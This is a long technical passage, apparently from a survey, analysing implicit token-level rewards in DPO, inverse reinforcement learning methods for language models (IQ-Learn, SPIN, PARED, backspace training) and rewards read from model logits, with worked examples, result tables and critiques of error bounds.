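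Suppose the data compare the A response only with "B c". A model can reach the correct gap of 1 by lowering the probability of B from 50% to 26.9%, or by leaving B at 50% and lowering the probability of c after B from 33% to 12%. Both changes give the same loss, but the probability of "B d" falls from 16.7% to 9.0% with the first and rises to 21.9% with the second. The data contain nothing about "B d", so its probability depends on how the network generalises. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes local credit as "weakly identified" when models are trained on whole responses.

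### The first tests, on Reddit summaries

Rafailov and colleagues tested their interpretation in 2024 on Pythia 2.8B, a small open model that they had trained with DPO to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, the writer had asked for a salary of 38,000 to 45,000 dollars and been offered 38,000. The researchers added two errors to a correct summary, changing the offer to 250,000 and the entry-level job to a management position, and coloured each token by its log-ratio. The wrong tokens stood out, while the others kept similar values in both versions. The second error was still visible after the first, which suggests that the first error did not distort the scores of all the tokens after it.

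Two more examples, with "busted knee" and "iPhone" as the planted errors, gave the same result. The researchers called these results qualitative and asked for larger studies. The examples don't show why the tokens scored badly. The model may have detected the errors, or DPO may simply have lowered the scores of words that were already unlikely.

The second test used beam search, which extends several partial responses at once and keeps only the most probable ones at each step. The token-level derivation gives a reason to expect this to help. A planner would normally look for the partial text with the highest sum of reward so far and soft value from there on, including the reference term. By the same cancellation as before, this sum equals $\tau$ times the text's log-probability under the ideal policy, plus a constant for the prompt, so searching for the most probable text under that policy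 is equivalent to the planner's search.

On 256 held-out posts, GPT-4 judged the model's summaries against the ones people had preferred. Keeping five beams instead of one raised the win rate by 10 to 15 points. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, even though GPT-4 tends to favour long answers. Rafailov and colleagues interpret this as over-optimisation, in which a stronger search exploits errors in the learned reward. The initial gain fits their theory, but it is weak evidence for meaningful token rewards because beam search, a much older technique for finding probable text, works without a reward.

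They also explained a puzzle that others had noticed. During DPO training, the probability of the preferred responses often goes down. The average log-ratio over responses drawn from the reference policy is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$$

The average log-ratio over the reference policy's responses is zero at the start of training and negative as soon as the model changes. In the four-response example, half of these responses have a log-ratio of 0.38 and half have −0.62, so the average is −0.12. Developers often create the reference policy by fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone. The preferred responses are then typical of the reference policy, so their average log-ratio has to fall as well. When Rafailov and colleagues skipped this fine-tuning, the log-ratios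 of the preferred responses stayed above zero.

Because probabilities sum to one, the lost probability moves to other responses, including some that nobody compared. The explanation is convincing, but it doesn't favour the token-level reading, because the formula holds for any two distributions, whether they are read as distributions over tokens or over whole responses.

### Rewards that depend on wording

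If a DPO-trained model has learned what people value, its log-ratios should also rank new responses correctly. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared two types of reward model, using the same starting language models, comparisons and loss for both. An implicit reward model uses the log-ratio of the whole response. An explicit reward model computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the network's internal representation of the prompt and response.

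In a small controlled test, Razin and colleagues used prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. They wrote four responses that agreed, labelled as preferred, and four that disagreed. Explicit and implicit reward models both learned to rank these responses perfectly, even on new prompts. The researchers then reworded the responses without changing their meaning. The explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models ranked only about 2% correctly. Guessing would give 50%, so the implicit models mostly reversed the intended preference on the new wordings.

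A larger experiment used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the average percentage of pairs that each kind ranked correctly.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New chat examples | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Maths | New maths examples | 97.1 | 97.2 |
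| Maths | Maths from a different benchmark | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The implicit models did worst, relative to the explicit ones, when the subject stayed the same but the wording changed. They did better on maths and code after training on chat, a result Razin and colleagues leave for future work to explain. Wording therefore doesn't fully account for the difference between the two kinds.

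To see why wording matters, suppose that after some prompt a model gives "Yes" and "Sure" a probability of 0.4 each, and "No" and "Nope" 0.1 each. People prefer "Yes" to "No". Assume, as Razin and colleagues do, that training changes only the network's last layer, which turns internal representations into logits. A DPO update then raises the logit of "Yes" and lowers that of "No", but leaves the other two unchanged. If each changes by 1, the probability of "Sure" falls from 0.4 to 0.25 and that of "Nope" from 0.1 to 0.06. Both have a log-ratio of −0.48, so the model gives "Sure" no advantage over "Nope".

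Razin and colleagues proved that this happens in general for responses of a single token. An implicit model ranks pairs of unseen tokens no better than chance, however long training lasts. An explicit model can succeed because "Sure" and "Yes" have similar representations, so raising the score of one tends to raise the score of the other.

The reversal seen in the controlled test can also occur with longer responses. The effect of an update on a new response is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the new response and one from a training response. Raising the probability of a token in the training response also raises the probability of matching tokens in the new response, but it tends to lower the probability of different tokens that could easily replace it in context. A paraphrase of a preferred response contains many such substitutes, so training can lower its reward. The same mechanism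 can raise the reward of a paraphrased bad response. The proof assumes fixed representations, but the problem also appeared in experiments that trained the whole network.

Another explanation had been that implicit models have a harder task because the same network must both judge and write responses. Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a graph that visit every point once and return to the start. These routes are easy to check but hard to find. A trained implicit model picked the correct route in 99.3% of new pairs, compared with 98.0% for an explicit model, but it produced no correct routes when asked to write them.

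In the claim about Q-functions, "optimal" means optimal given the penalty, so an optimal policy can still fail almost every time. Suppose the reference policy finds a correct route once in a billion attempts. At a penalty strength of 1, a reward that favours correct routes by 1 raises this to at most about 2.7 in a billion.

These experiments test whole responses and don't directly test the rewards of individual tokens. But if rewording a response changes the sum of its token rewards so much, it would be surprising if the individual rewards were a reliable guide to quality.

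### What the token rewards contain

*Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) displays the token rewards for a pair of chat responses, and the results are less encouraging than the Reddit examples. DPO gave nearly uniform rewards. It marked down several wrong tokens, such as an incorrect "13", but missed subtler differences between the two responses. Like the salary example, this is weak evidence, since it is a single pair chosen to illustrate the advantages of a competing method.

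*Se-DPO* (2026) tracked token rewards during training. The ranking of tokens by the size of their reward gradually approached the final ranking, but the top 20% of tokens at earlier checkpoints overlapped only partly with the final top 20%. In a separate run with the paper's own method, which learns how much weight to give each token, the early and final top 20% shared 33.6% of their tokens, compared with 20% expected by chance. A developer who inspects a half-trained model could therefore get a rather different idea of which tokens matter than they would from the final model.

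Log-ratios can be concentrated on the relevant tokens when the two policies differ in one clear respect. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) compared Llama 3.1 8B with itself under two prompts, one that included a detail about the user, such as a preference for mornings, and one that left it blank. The log-probabilities differed mostly on tokens related to that detail. The comparison involved no preference training, though. Training on 60,000 preference pairs changes a model in many ways at once, so its effects are harder to separate.

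Scores for longer stretches of text are more informative. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, tested whether reward models could identify the better of two responses from the first half of each. The table shows the percentage of pairs ranked correctly by ordinary explicit models, DPO-style implicit models, and explicit models that Nikulkov trained to predict their final score at every token.

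| Base model | Explicit: full / half | Implicit: full / half | Trained at every token: full / half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9 / 48.0 | 78.2 / 73.6 | 84.2 / 63.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3 / 52.0 | 83.0 / 77.8 | 90.4 / 74.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5 / 60.1 | 82.6 / 78.3 | 93.6 / 88.9 |

The ordinary explicit models were better on full responses but close to chance on half responses, because their training ignores every score except the last. The implicit models lost only about 5 points when they saw half the text. This is the best evidence here that DPO's log-ratios contain useful information before a response is finished. However, it applies to long sums of token rewards, in which errors on individual tokens can average out.

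Half a response may also be enough because much of the difference in quality appears early. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, cut 1,000 pairs of responses at various points, had language models complete them, and scored the results. The gap between completions of the better and worse responses opened early and then grew more and more slowly. DPO's loss has no term for this early gap, so the gap between two complete responses can be large while the gap between their openings is close to zero, even though a model has to write the opening first.

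Xiao and colleagues therefore cut both responses in each training pair to the length of the shorter one. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, this raised the length-adjusted win rate of a DPO-trained Mistral model from 12.9% to 24.7%. In theory, adding the correct soft values at the cut would leave the optimal policy unchanged, so a large gain suggests that ordinary DPO was still far from that policy. But the practical method omits the soft values, and equal lengths also remove any incentive to write longer responses, which could explain part of the gain. Results for stronger models were mixed. Llama-3-Instruct improved from 65.9% to 70.4% on the same measure but fell from 36.3% to 29.1% on another test, Arena-Hard.

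Maths offers a stricter test, because people can mark the exact step where a solution goes wrong. On ProcessBench, a collection of solutions marked this way, Gao and colleagues measured an F1 score of 27.8 out of 100 for a small DPO-trained model. (This score combines accuracy on flawed and on correct solutions.) A similar model trained on right and wrong final answers instead of comparisons scored 25.4. The score rose to 39.1 when they kept the log-ratio but trained its running total, divided by length, to predict after every token whether the solution would end correctly. The same change helped much less with picking the best of several complete solutions, where accuracy rose from 25.1% or 26.3% to 28.1%. We would expect this pattern if ordinary training gets the total for a whole solution roughly right but distributes it poorly among the tokens.

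Nikulkov found a smaller benefit with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. DPO-style rewards scored 43.2 on ProcessBench, and training at every token raised the score only to 44.9. A model trained on individually labeled human-readable steps scored 78.3, although it had nine times as many parameters.

The target that Gao and colleagues used is closely related to the soft value. Suppose a correct solution has a return of 1 and a wrong one has a return of 0. If the reference policy would finish a partial solution correctly with probability $p$, its soft value is

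$$V(s) = \tau \log\big(1 - p + p\,e^{1/\tau}\big)$$

which rises with $p$. At a penalty strength of 1, a token that raises the chance of success from 10% to 50% raises the soft value from 0.16 to 0.62, so its ideal log-ratio is 0.46. Every sampled solution provides evidence about $p$ at each of its tokens, whereas the ordinary loss checks only the total at the end. The right value of $p$ also depends on who finishes the solution, so Gao and colleagues keep updating their reward model with new samples as the policy improves.

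## Fitting demonstrations by inverse reinforcement learning

Most human text, such as an answer or a translation, comes with no record of which alternatives the writer would have liked less. Inverse reinforcement learning can infer a reward from such demonstrations alone, but for text, supervised fine-tuning already solves the simplest version of the problem. To get a different result, researchers have to add something, and they have tried penalising large rewards, letting the model delete tokens, and comparing demonstrations with the model's own responses. These additions often improve quality or variety, but they also partly determine the inferred reward.

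### A contest between a reward and a policy

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, began with the maximum entropy objective, a general form of the method that Ziebart and colleagues applied to taxi routes. For text at a temperature of 1, it is

$$\max_r \min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim D}[R(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[R(x,y) - \log \pi(y \mid x)\big] - \psi(r)$$

where $D$ stands for the demonstrations. A good reward gives the demonstrations a high return compared with what any rival policy could earn. The rival also earns a bonus for randomness, which is the $-\log \pi$ term. The function $\psi$ penalises rewards that the researcher considers implausible, such as very large ones.

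Earlier methods solved this with nested loops, repeatedly adjusting the reward and training a policy against it. Some newer methods trained the two together as adversaries, which is often unstable. Garg and colleagues avoided both by optimizing over the soft Q-function $q$ instead of the reward. The best competing policy is a softmax over the soft Q-values, and its entropy-regularized return is the soft value of the prompt. The Q-values also determine the reward through $r(s,a) = q(s,a) - \gamma V(s')$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $V(s')$ is the soft value of the next state. A researcher can therefore train one function and calculate both the policy and the reward from it.

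The method worked well on simulated robots. After one demonstration, a humanoid figure scored 5,227 at walking, compared with 5,313 for the expert and 233 for a leading adversarial method. On a simpler robot, the inferred rewards had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones. Text is a different problem because a language model can't return to an earlier text the way a robot can recover its earlier position after stumbling.

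### Without a penalty, the answer is supervised fine-tuning

Suppose there is no penalty and no discount. Once the best rival has been substituted in, the objective is

$$J(q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim D}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{n} \big(q(s_t,y_t) - V(s_{t+1})\big) - V(x)\Big]$$

where $V$ is zero after the end-of-sequence token. The soft values can be regrouped by moving each one along by a position. $V(x)$ then goes with the first token, $V(s_2)$ goes with the second, and so on:

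$$J(q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim D}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{n} \big(q(s_t,y_t) - V(s_t)\big)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim D}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \pi(y_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

This is the log-likelihood that supervised fine-tuning maximises. The sequence-level reading gives the same objective. Before the change of variable, the objective is the average of $R(x,y) - V(x)$ over the demonstrations. Since $V(x) = \log Z(x)$, this is the average log-probability of the demonstrations under a softmax over whole responses.

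Suppose that, for the prompt with four possible responses, the demonstrators write the A response 47.5% of the time and each B response 17.5% of the time. A reward of zero everywhere gives an objective of $-\log 4$, or −1.39. The true returns of 2, 1, 1 and 1 give an average return of 1.475 and a soft value of 2.744, so the objective rises to −1.27. No reward gives a higher objective, although adding the same number to every return leaves it unchanged.

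Cundy and Ermon (2023), in *SequenceMatch*, showed that IQ-Learn's objective for text becomes a weighted likelihood as the penalty goes to zero. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, proved the undiscounted case and concluded that supervised fine-tuning learns a token-level reward as well as a policy. This is correct, but shaping still allows the return to be divided among tokens in any other way, so the reward contains no information that the token probabilities lack.

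Li and colleagues also proved that the error in the reward is at most a multiple of the error in the policy. The proof requires a penalty strong enough to single out one reward. The equivalence with supervised fine-tuning requires no penalty, so the bound doesn't cover the rewards of an ordinary fine-tuned model.

Adding only a discount, so that each later step counts for less, changes little. Garg and colleagues proved that the soft values still cancel in the same way, so the objective becomes a likelihood in which token $t$ has weight $\gamma^{t-1}$. At a discount of 0.95, the hundredth token has 0.6% of the weight of the first. A model flexible enough to match every token probability would still reach the same solution, but a more limited model would fit the beginnings of responses better and the endings worse.

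### Penalising large rewards

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept the penalty. If it is proportional to the squared reward of each demonstrated token, the loss follows in two steps. The reward is $q(s,a) - \gamma V(s')$, and the softmax gives $q(s,a) = V(s) + \log \pi(a \mid s)$. Substituting the second into the first gives a loss per token of

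$$-\log \pi(a \mid s) + \lambda\big[\log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma V(s')\big]^2$$

The first term is the ordinary next-token loss. The second is a squared temporal-difference term, which compares the values of two successive states. Setting $\lambda$ to zero recovers supervised fine-tuning. Garg and colleagues had derived nearly the same loss for robots, but Wulfmeier and colleagues made the likelihood explicit and adjusted the strength of the temporal-difference term.

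The squared term pulls the model towards treating the demonstrated responses as equally good. Suppose demonstrators answer "Yes" 90% of the time and "No" 10% of the time, and either answer ends the response. The soft value of the prompt can offset the average log-probability, so the term penalises only the variation around that average. The best model is therefore more varied than the demonstrators, answering "Yes" 87% of the time at $\lambda = 0.1$ and 78% of the time at $\lambda = 0.5$.

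With one demonstration per prompt, which is the usual case, the effect is less direct. A sufficiently flexible network could then make the squared term zero without changing any probability. It would only have to shift the logits at each position so that

$$V(s_t) = -\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t} \log \pi(y_k \mid s_k)$$

The soft value would then predict how improbable the rest of the demonstration is. A real network has to make this prediction from the text so far, with parameters shared across all prompts, so the term can affect the policy only through how the network generalises. If the network treats similar prompts alike, their demonstrations act somewhat like several responses to one prompt, which again pushes the policy towards variety.

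The discount $\gamma$ sets how far ahead the forecast extends. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the improbability of a token ten positions away counts for 35% of its full amount. Wulfmeier and colleagues also describe inverse reinforcement learning as matching the states the expert visits as well as the expert's actions. This is an extra requirement for a robot, but not for text, where the probability of reaching a partial text is the product of the token probabilities that lead to it. A model that matches every token choice therefore also matches the states.

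### Tests on T5 and PaLM 2

Wulfmeier and colleagues tested the loss on two families of Google models. They fine-tuned T5 models of three sizes, from 250 million to 3 billion parameters, on GSM8k, a set of school maths problems, and on XSUM, which asks for one-sentence summaries of news articles. They also fine-tuned a small PaLM 2 model on GSM8k, on TLDR's summaries of Reddit posts, and on WMT22, which has 285 million examples of English-to-German translation.

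The T5 models improved slightly in quality and more clearly in variety, measured by how much a model's outputs overlap with one another. Rewarding randomness at each token during ordinary training was a poor substitute, because stronger rewards sharply reduced performance. The PaLM 2 models trained with the penalty did better than the ordinary ones on all three tasks when sampled at low temperatures.

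On translation, ordinary training reached a test score of 32.3 in BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. Training with the penalty scored between 33.7 and 35.7 at each of seven strengths from 0.05 to 1, with no steady trend. Since even the weakest penalty raised the score, the gain may come more from reduced overfitting than from any particular reward. Results on the smallest subsets of XSUM also suggest this, because models there got worse as ordinary training continued but not when trained with the penalty.

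The extra training time is modest because the loss needs only the demonstrations. An update took 196 milliseconds instead of 189 for the smallest T5 model, and 1,355 instead of 1,031 for the largest. An online version, which also trains on responses sampled from the model, took three to five times as long as ordinary training. It made the outputs more varied but barely improved accuracy.

Wulfmeier and colleagues also tried generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in which a second network is trained to distinguish the model's tokens from the demonstrators', and the model is rewarded when that network misclassifies its tokens. Each update required more computation, and training was hard to stabilise. If the second network gives mostly negative rewards, the model can avoid them by ending its response immediately, and if the rewards are mostly positive, it can collect more by writing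 up to the length limit.

### Do the inferred rewards track quality?

Wulfmeier and colleagues tested whether the inferred rewards are meaningful by summing the token rewards in each complete response and comparing the totals with standard measures of quality. The table shows rank correlations, where 1 means the two orderings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Task | Measure of quality | With the penalty | Likelihood only |
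|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR | ROUGE-1 (shared words) | 0.64 | −0.05 |
| TLDR | ROUGE-2 (shared word pairs) | 0.41 | −0.04 |
| WMT22 | BLEU | 0.43 | −0.05 |
| GSM8k | Correct final answer | 0.17 | −0.02 |

These figures come from the online version, in which model-generated text made up 10% of the mix. The scored responses also came from the model, so the reward function had been trained on examples of the kind of text it later scored. Wulfmeier and colleagues found this important for consistent correlations, so the table doesn't show what can be learned from demonstrations alone.

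The comparison also puts plain likelihood training at a disadvantage. Without a discount, a return calculated from a model's logits equals the log-probability of the response plus the soft value of the prompt. Likelihood training leaves that soft value arbitrary, so when researchers pool responses to many prompts, it can hide any relationship between log-probability and quality. A discount makes this worse because part of the arbitrary value at every later position also remains in the return. Ranking several responses to the same prompt without a discount would remove the problem. The correlations of 0.64 and 0.43 are still informative, but the gap between the columns probably overstates how much more the penalised model has learned about quality.

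The correlation on GSM8k may be low because only the final number counts towards the score, so the rewards for most tokens in a solution are unrelated to it. A reward spread over every token is better suited to summaries, where each word can add to the overlap, than to math problems, where the answer is either right or wrong.

### Letting the model take back a token

Online training helps robots because they can learn to recover from mistakes. Wulfmeier and colleagues illustrated this with a small grid on which 10% of moves went wrong. When the agent could return to its path, online training succeeded over 11% more often than offline training. When it couldn't, as in ordinary text generation, the difference was within the margin of error.

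Cundy and Ermon removed this restriction by adding a backspace to the vocabulary. A model that has written "the old dig" can delete "dig" and try again. Demonstrations don't normally contain deletions, so Cundy and Ermon inserted random wrong tokens into them, each followed by a backspace. They trained the model with a penalty on both the demonstrations and its own samples, which gave it practice handling text that no demonstrator would have written.

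The backspace also changes the mathematics of both readings, because the possible texts no longer form a tree. A model can reach "the old" by typing it directly or by typing a third word and deleting it. Because the model could type and delete forever, the soft values need a discount to guarantee a solution. Each finished text also has many editing histories, and its probability is the sum of their probabilities. A softmax over complete action sequences is therefore a softmax over histories, and it counts every detour as a separate option, much as an ordinary softmax counts every paraphrase.

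Cundy and Ermon fine-tuned Llama 2 7B this way. On web text, a measure of similarity to human writing rose from 0.85 with ordinary training to 0.91. Adding the backspace without changing the loss gave 0.84, so the backspace alone was not enough. A simpler method that penalises repetition reached 0.89. On multiplication problems, accuracy rose from 49% to between 53% and 56%. When the researchers inserted wrong digits at the start of four answers to addition and subtraction problems, the model deleted them every time but didn't always reach the correct answer.

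These gains are fairly small given the extra training time. On web text with a context of 1,024 tokens, each training step took more than five times as long as usual, mainly because it required generating samples from the model and computing the loss on them.

### Comparing demonstrations with the model's own responses

A second family of methods treats the whole response as one action. It compares what the demonstrators wrote with what the model writes for the same prompts. Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, explain the idea through a classifier that has to tell the two apart. If $\mu$ is the distribution of demonstrations and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the current model, an ideal classifier that sees equal numbers of both has log-odds of

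$$\log \frac{\mu(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

On the sequence-level reading at a temperature of 1, this is the return of the response plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Suppose the model in the four-response example picks A half the time and the demonstrators pick it 73.1% of the time. The log-ratios are then the same ones from which DPO recovered the gap between the returns.

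*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024) turns this comparison into a training method called SPIN. It uses a loss like DPO's, with the demonstration as the preferred response and the model's own response as the rejected one. After each round, the updated model generates new rejected responses. When SPIN was applied to a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning, the first round did about as well as DPO training on 62,000 new examples, and the second did better on most of the tests.

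In theory, SPIN has the same target as supervised fine-tuning. If a round of training with penalty strength $\tau$ finds the exact optimum, the new model is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\mu(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\tau}$$

At $\tau = 1$, this is the distribution of the demonstrations. At $\tau = 0.1$, it overshoots, so in the example the model would pick A more than 99.99% of the time and the next round would push it back towards B. Training settles only when the model's responses have the same distribution as the demonstrations, because the preferred and rejected responses are then indistinguishable. Any lasting advantage over supervised fine-tuning must therefore come from how real networks learn from limited data.

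Li and colleagues found that this advantage was moderate. They trained four models on the same 100,000 demonstrations and had GPT-4o compare SPIN's responses with those of supervised fine-tuning. SPIN won between 51% and 59% of the comparisons on three sets of prompts. GSIL, another method that uses the model's own responses, won between 53% and 61%. Li and colleagues were testing their own reinforcement learning method, Dense-Path REINFORCE, which did somewhat better.

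SPIN has an implicit reward in the log-ratio between the new model and the old, but it doesn't produce an explicit one that a person could inspect. Li and colleagues report that *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, a 2024 paper on learning rewards from demonstrations, identified SPIN as a special case of inverse reinforcement learning, and that its analysis stays at the level of whole responses.

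The comparison also relies on the unchecked assumption that the demonstration is better than the model's response. The model may sometimes write a better answer than the demonstrator, but SPIN will still treat it as the rejected response because it labels responses by who wrote them, not by which one people prefer.

### Matching features instead of texts

An unrestricted classifier can exploit any difference between the two sources, including irrelevant typographical quirks. Restricting it to chosen features avoids this. If the reward must be a weighted sum of features, the method can match only the features' averages. Suppose length is the only feature, the demonstrations all have 100 words and the model's responses all have 150. The reward will favour shorter responses, but a model that writes 50 words half the time and 150 the other half will match the average.

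*Matching Features, Not Tokens* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, March 2026) introduced energy-based fine-tuning, which uses a much richer set of features. According to Wiliński and colleagues, it compares a frozen language model's average internal activations on demonstrations with those on responses to the same context from the model being trained. The reward for reinforcement learning comes directly from the mismatch, so there is no classifier to train. The practical version also keeps the ordinary next-token loss. Because the features come from inside a network, a high reward is hard to interpret.

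At the opposite extreme, PARED, a method by Wiliński and colleagues, works entirely at the response level, giving each response one reward. It describes a response with eight numbers: scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, the shares of five topics, and length. A logistic classifier uses these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products, 44 quantities in all, to separate demonstrations from the model's responses. The reward is the logarithm of the classifier's probability that the response is a demonstration. The method can match the averages of the 44 quantities, and two responses with the same eight numbers always get the same reward.

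AI models wrote the demonstrations, although the paper's title suggests that humans did. GPT-5.1 wrote one set, with separate answers for adults and children, and DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote another for UltraFeedback, a general collection of prompts. The table shows how often another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, preferred the trained model's answer to the original chatbot's, excluding ties.

| Model and demonstrations | Supervised fine-tuning | PARED from the original chatbot | PARED after supervised fine-tuning |
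|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, 4,000 by GPT-5.1 | 79.0% | 72.1% | 85.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, 500 by GPT-5.1 | 57.9% | 64.6% | 65.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B, 4,000 by GPT-5.1 | 50.1% | 51.7% | 61.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, 4,000 by DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.1% | 71.7% | 66.6% |

PARED improved on supervised fine-tuning in all four settings when applied after it. DPO on SPIN-style pairs, in which demonstrations are preferred to the model's earlier responses, reached 82.0% in the first setting, with a confidence interval that overlaps PARED's.

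It is less clear that the reward learned from demonstrations caused the gains. Two of the eight features are quality scores from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, so the reward also draws on an outside judgment of what makes a good answer. Wiliński and colleagues tested this by using the average of those two scores as the reward. After supervised fine-tuning, this did worse than PARED on Qwen, at 73.8% against 85.8%, but much better on Gemma, at 75.9% against 61.8%. Learning the feature weights from demonstrations therefore helped on Qwen but seems to have hurt on Gemma.

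The measurements of imitation are also mixed. When training started from the original Qwen chatbot, it reduced the distance between the model's features and those of the demonstrations by 69% on the first set and 78% on the second. After supervised fine-tuning, PARED increased the distance. In the 85.8% result, the judge therefore preferred the answers of a model whose features had moved further from the demonstrations.

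Because the reward has so few parts, the researchers could see how a model exploited it. In one experiment, they trained the classifier once and kept it fixed. It had learned that longer responses were more likely to be demonstrations, and during training the average response grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, compared with 532 for the demonstrations. The classifier came to rate the model's responses as more typical of the demonstrators than the real demonstrations. Retraining the classifier on recent responses kept the average near 648 tokens and raised the win rate from 58.1% to 85.8%. Removing length from the features worked almost as well, with a win rate of 83.7% even with a fixed classifier.

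Choosing among finished responses gave a smaller benefit. The classifier distinguished demonstrations from another model's responses fairly reliably, but when it picked the best of 16 responses from that model, the judge preferred its choice to a random one only 58.2% of the time. Distinguishing responses from two sources is easier than ranking responses from one, and the responses here were rather similar.

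### Assumptions and costs at each level

The main assumption of the token-level methods is in the penalty, which squares the rewards and so favours dividing a return into many small parts. The discount determines how much of the future each part should reflect. The response-level methods don't divide the return, but they assume either that demonstrations are better than the model's responses or that a short list of features covers what people value.

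These methods need different amounts of computing power, mostly because of sampling. The offline loss of Wulfmeier and colleagues reuses the fine-tuning data and lengthens each update by 4% to 44%. SPIN generates new responses for every round. PARED generates responses throughout training, scores them with a large model and keeps retraining its classifier. This sampling lets SPIN and PARED train on the model's own mistakes, which are missing from an offline method's data. Nobody has compared the offline loss with PARED on the same models and data, so the published results don't show which uses computing power better.

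Both levels are flawed guides to what human writers value. A token-level fit rewards anything writers do often, including common misspellings. At the sequence level, PARED's topic, length and quality features are mostly unaffected by spelling, but they would also miss a writer's dry humour or habit of admitting doubt unless it affected the helpfulness score.

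## Reading a reward out of a trained model's logits

Li and colleagues (not the group behind *Beyond Imitation*) claim in *Generalist Reward Models* that if next-token training already solves an inverse reinforcement learning problem, anyone who can see a trained model's logits should be able to calculate a reward from them. They call this the endogenous reward and propose it as a replacement for reward models trained on human preferences. For a whole response, the reward is the log-probability plus a constant for the prompt, so it measures quality only if likely responses tend to be good. For a single token, it also depends on an arbitrary feature of the model's logits.

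### The endogenous reward

Write $f(s,a)$ for the model's logit for token $a$ after text $s$, and $\hat\pi$ for its probabilities. The endogenous reward is the logit minus the soft value of the text that the token leads to:

$$\hat r(s,a) = f(s,a) - V(s')$$

The calculation needs no training and no sampling. Along a response, the soft values cancel and leave

$$\sum_t \hat r(s_t,y_t) = \tau \log \hat\pi(y \mid x) + V(x)$$

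Two responses to one prompt share $V(x)$, so the more probable one always has the higher reward.

Li and colleagues present an existing technique, the generative verifier, as a special case. A generative verifier is a model prompted with a question, an answer, and a request to judge whether the answer is correct. Its probability of "Yes" is the reward. The match isn't exact because the answer is now part of the prompt, so two answers no longer share $V(x)$ and it doesn't cancel. In practice, the probabilities of "Yes" are compared directly, without accounting for $V(x)$, which is sensible because probabilities don't depend on arbitrary constants.

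### What the error bounds guarantee

The first theorem bounds the error in predicted preferences between two responses. It assumes that the demonstrators follow a softmax over the soft Q-values of some true reward, and that the model's log-probability for any token differs from theirs by at most $\varepsilon$. Over $T$ tokens, a response's log-probability can then be wrong by up to $T\varepsilon$, and the gap between two responses' returns by up to $2\tau T\varepsilon$. The Bradley–Terry model converts this gap into a preference probability using a curve whose slope never exceeds 1/4, so the error in that probability is at most $\tau T\varepsilon/2$.

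For 500 tokens, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and a temperature of 1, the bound is 2.5, which guarantees nothing because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. The assumption is also hard to satisfy, since $\varepsilon$ is the largest error for any token after any text. A model that makes one rare token ten times too likely has an $\varepsilon$ of at least 2.3.

The second theorem bounds how far the true expected returns of two policies fall short of the demonstrators'. For the original model, the bound grows with $T^2\varepsilon$, because a mistake at one token can reduce the reward at every later token. For a policy that maximises the endogenous reward, the bound is $2\tau T\varepsilon$. Li and colleagues say this is, to their knowledge, the first theoretical proof that reinforcement learning works for language models.

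The proof of the linear bound uses shaping to replace the model's soft values with the true ones. This leaves the best policy unchanged and brings the inferred return of any response within $\tau T\varepsilon$ of its true return. The new policy can lose up to $2\tau T\varepsilon$, because the inferred return can be too high by $\tau T\varepsilon$ for its own responses and too low by the same amount for the demonstrators'.

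A smaller upper bound doesn't prove that the new policy is better, and the bound for the original model is loose. If no log-probability is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$, the KL divergence between the demonstrators and the model is at most $\varepsilon^2/2$ per token, or $T\varepsilon^2/2$ per response. Pinsker's inequality then implies that the probabilities the demonstrators and the model give to any set of responses differ by at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{T}/2$.

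If the return of a whole response lies between 0 and 1, as when a maths answer is right or wrong, the original model falls short of the demonstrators by at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{T}/2$, or 0.11 in the 500-token example. The bound for the new policy is 10. If each token can earn a reward of up to 1, as the theorem assumes, the bounds are 56 for the original model and 10 for the new policy. The new policy's advantage therefore depends on returns that can grow with length.

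### Which change produces the gain

Any model is already the best policy for its own endogenous reward when the objective includes an entropy bonus at the same temperature, so training on that objective would change nothing. The second theorem omits the bonus, so its new policy maximises the return alone. Since the return is the log-probability plus a constant, that policy always gives the most probable complete response.

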